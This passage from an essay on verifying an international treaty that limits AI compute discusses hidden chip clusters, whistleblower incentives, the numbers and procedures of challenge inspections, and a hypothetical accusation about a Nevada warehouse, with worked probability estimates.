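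Harack and colleagues warn that armed forces may refuse to reveal where all their chips are, because an enemy that learned the locations could attack the chips. They suggest studying monitored data centres in containers that the owner could move to undisclosed places. This would protect the chips, but inspectors could not visit unannounced and would have to rely on the monitoring equipment.

### Engineers and whistleblowers

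People who worked on a hidden cluster could reveal it even if its building looked ordinary. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Baker and colleagues note that such lists probably omit construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a covert project in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A careful government would reduce these chances by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely.

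The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe transit. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards modelled on a US financial regulator's program, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards could encourage false reports, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only for independently confirmed claims.

They also propose a way to help employees notice a false declaration. An engineer would read the parts of the employer's declaration that cover the engineer's own work, on a screen that neither the employer's representative nor the inspector could see. The inspector would know that the engineer had read them, but not what they said. If the declaration omitted a project, the engineer could report this later at a private meeting.

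Interviews could also expose people who do not intend to reveal anything, because liars may contradict one another. But the draft treaty lets an engineer's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. An engineer is unlikely to confess to a secret project in front of the government that ordered it, which is why UNMOVIC wanted private interviews in Iraq.

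An interview can strengthen other evidence but cannot clear a state, because well-coached engineers in a guilty state would deny knowing of a hidden cluster, just as engineers in an innocent state would.

### Research that needs only one server

All these forms of access work best against large projects. Scher cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size, and the draft treaty would not require states to register them because its registration limit is 16 H100s.

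A state could therefore improve its training methods in an office, leaving inspectors almost nothing to visit. It would still need a large cluster to train a powerful model with those methods. Scher proposes reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. This would prevent the state from using secret research on those clusters, but not on a hidden one, which would also need fewer chips because of the improved methods.

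Scher lists 28 possible checks on AI research and concludes that secret data centres remain the hardest problem. This problem will get harder if AI systems take over the research, because a covert project would then involve few people who could reveal it.

### Three inspections a year or seven

The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year arose because, as Daley explains, instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Inspectors therefore had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but a visit also gave them a chance to spy.

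The table shows the probability that a given number of visits would expose a covert program at least once, if each visit had the same independent chance of doing so. The last column is the yearly limit on challenge inspections in the draft AI treaty.

| Chance per visit | 3 visits | 7 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 18% |
| 10% | 27% | 52% | 88% |
| 30% | 66% | 92% | 99.9% |

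Three visits based on good leads are worth far more than twenty based on guesses, but the Soviet and US governments were arguing about the number of visits. Opponents of a test ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but they assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

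Daley expects the same dispute over AI, and thinks it would feed on itself:

1. The inspected state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts access.
2. Restricted access leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Officials and politicians in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the inspected state's fear of spying.

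Better technology may not protect the inspected state's secrets. Software that can detect a forbidden training run may also reveal, from chip failures and power use, how reliable a country's computing is or how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state must also consider what a rival could learn from the same data in ten years with better software.

### Letting the inspected state check what inspectors learn

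Daley's main proposal is "filterability". Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The state would then not have to trust inspectors to be discreet, as Iraq had to with UNSCOM, which US intelligence used for spying.

In Cankaya and colleagues' device, a splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that they receive only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. This could reduce the state's fear of spying at a declared cluster, and it might then accept monitoring it would otherwise refuse.

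But the device does not cover undeclared clusters, which may be what the accuser fears most. Even an owner who knows exactly what the inspectors received cannot know what they will deduce by combining it with satellite images and hiring records. No one can filter what a human inspector sees while walking through a building. A strict filter may even strengthen the demand for more access, since a suspicious politician can object that the inspectors saw only hashes.

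The draft treaty would require its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered, so that each could reach its own conclusions. This would make the body's findings more credible to the two governments, but it would also give each country's data to the other's analysts.

Daley accepts that filterability would slow the loop but not stop it. To limit demands for stronger proof, he proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test the suggested ways of cheating. A government that wanted more access would then need evidence that a method of cheating worked, not just that it might. Scientists did similar joint work before the 1996 test ban treaty, but it took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin before any treaty exists.

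### A rival names a warehouse

Suppose China and the United States have adopted the draft treaty, and an informer tells China that a warehouse in Nevada holds 10,000 unregistered H100s. China notifies the United States, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain within five days. The United States might send electricity bills showing that the warehouse uses 0.2 MW. The bills would be strong evidence against a running cluster of that size, which needs about 10 MW, but not against chips stored in crates.

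If China is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves, the United States must open the building within 24 hours. During that time, foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. If China waits for the explanation before asking, inspectors arrive about six days after the accusation. That is soon enough to interrupt a training run of 10^25 operations, which would take such a cluster about 29 days.

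But officials can start searching vehicles only after the Council has acted. In the five days before that, a few dozen trucks could remove all the servers. Inspectors might still find the heavy power cables and cooling equipment that a cluster needs, but servers stored in crates would leave no such traces. It would be safer to start the searches when China makes the accusation.

The inspectors, whom both governments have approved, would trace the power supply, look for cooling equipment, open crates and compare serial numbers with the chip register. They might find the cluster, or they might find 40 unregistered servers holding 320 chips, which would break the registration rule but be far too few to confirm the accusation. In the second case, the United States would have to show where the servers came from, and the inspectors might recount the stock at the company that owned them.

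Suppose the inspectors find nothing. Before the visit, China thought there was a 50% chance that the United States had a hidden cluster, and a 60% chance that any such cluster was in this warehouse. If the inspectors had a 95% chance of recognising a cluster there, the visit had a 57% chance of finding a hidden cluster if one existed, and China's belief should fall to 30%. If China also thinks there was an even chance that trucks had removed the chips first, its belief should fall only to 42%. Watching the warehouse earlier would therefore benefit an innocent United States as much as China.

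### When the rival names another warehouse

The same informer now names a second building. China should give this tip less weight because the first one failed. Suppose China was originally 70% sure the informer was reliable, and that a reliable informer is right 80% of the time and an unreliable one 5% of the time. The first tip then had about a 58% chance of being right. Now that it has failed, the second has a 30% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 12% chance.

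An agreement could not simply forbid repeat challenges, because a guilty state might have moved its computing cluster from the first warehouse to another. The agreement could let an accuser name several related buildings at once and have officials watch them all until inspectors had visited each one. For later challenges based on the same source, it could require independent evidence, such as a satellite image or a purchase record.

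The draft treaty relies on its limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. This restrains a rival that wants to use inspections for harassment or spying, but a guilty state could wait until the rival had used them up. The limit also doesn't discourage a rival from guessing where to look. If a rival searched 20 buildings picked at random from 1,000 that could hold the cluster and found nothing, its belief that the cluster existed would fall only from 50% to 49.5%, so the inspected state would gain almost nothing by opening them.

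### Closing a case

Neither of the draft treaty's articles on accusations defines what would close a case. An AI agreement could set out a procedure in advance:

1. The accuser states which building it suspects, how large a cluster it expects and when the cluster was there. It gives its evidence to the inspectors in confidence.
2. Officials start watching the building at once, while the accused state supplies power, delivery and rental records.
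3. Inspectors follow an agreed checklist. They enter every room, trace the power supply and compare every AI chip with the register.
4. They report that they found a violation, found none, or could not decide. If they could not decide, they list the evidence that would settle the matter.
5. If they found none, the case stays closed unless the accuser brings new evidence from another source.

An inspector's finding that a building holds no cluster would apply only to that building on that date. An empty room today would not disprove a claim that the cluster was there last year, so the accused state would have to rely on electricity and chip records from that time. The state could cover equipment to protect unrelated secrets, provided that inspectors could still rule out a cluster underneath.

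This procedure would let an innocent state close one case, which Iraq had no way to do. A rival could still believe that the cluster is somewhere else, but it would need new evidence to demand another visit.

### Who decides

The draft treaty's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to approve every challenge inspection. In the Nevada case, the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own warehouse. A refusal would count against it, but China would still not know what was inside.

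The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But Scher notes that no government has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern of computing activity would lead to a visit without any government having to accuse another.

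A trigger would need a low rate of false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 5,000 large buildings each year, inspectors would make 50 unnecessary visits, more than twice the draft treaty's limit. A trigger also could not respond to an informer's tip about crates in a warehouse. For such cases, Scher suggests international search warrants, which could be approved by a judge the host country had accepted before any accusation. The country could not then veto a particular search.

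After the visit, the inspectors should report the facts, and somebody else has to decide what those facts mean. The draft treaty leaves that decision to the same Council, which could find that the United States had broken the treaty only if the United States agreed. If the Council deadlocked, another article would allow China to act alone on "credible evidence", first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. The Council would review the action, but could condemn it only if China agreed. An accuser that an empty warehouse didn't convince could then decide for itself whether to attack, as the United States did in 2003.
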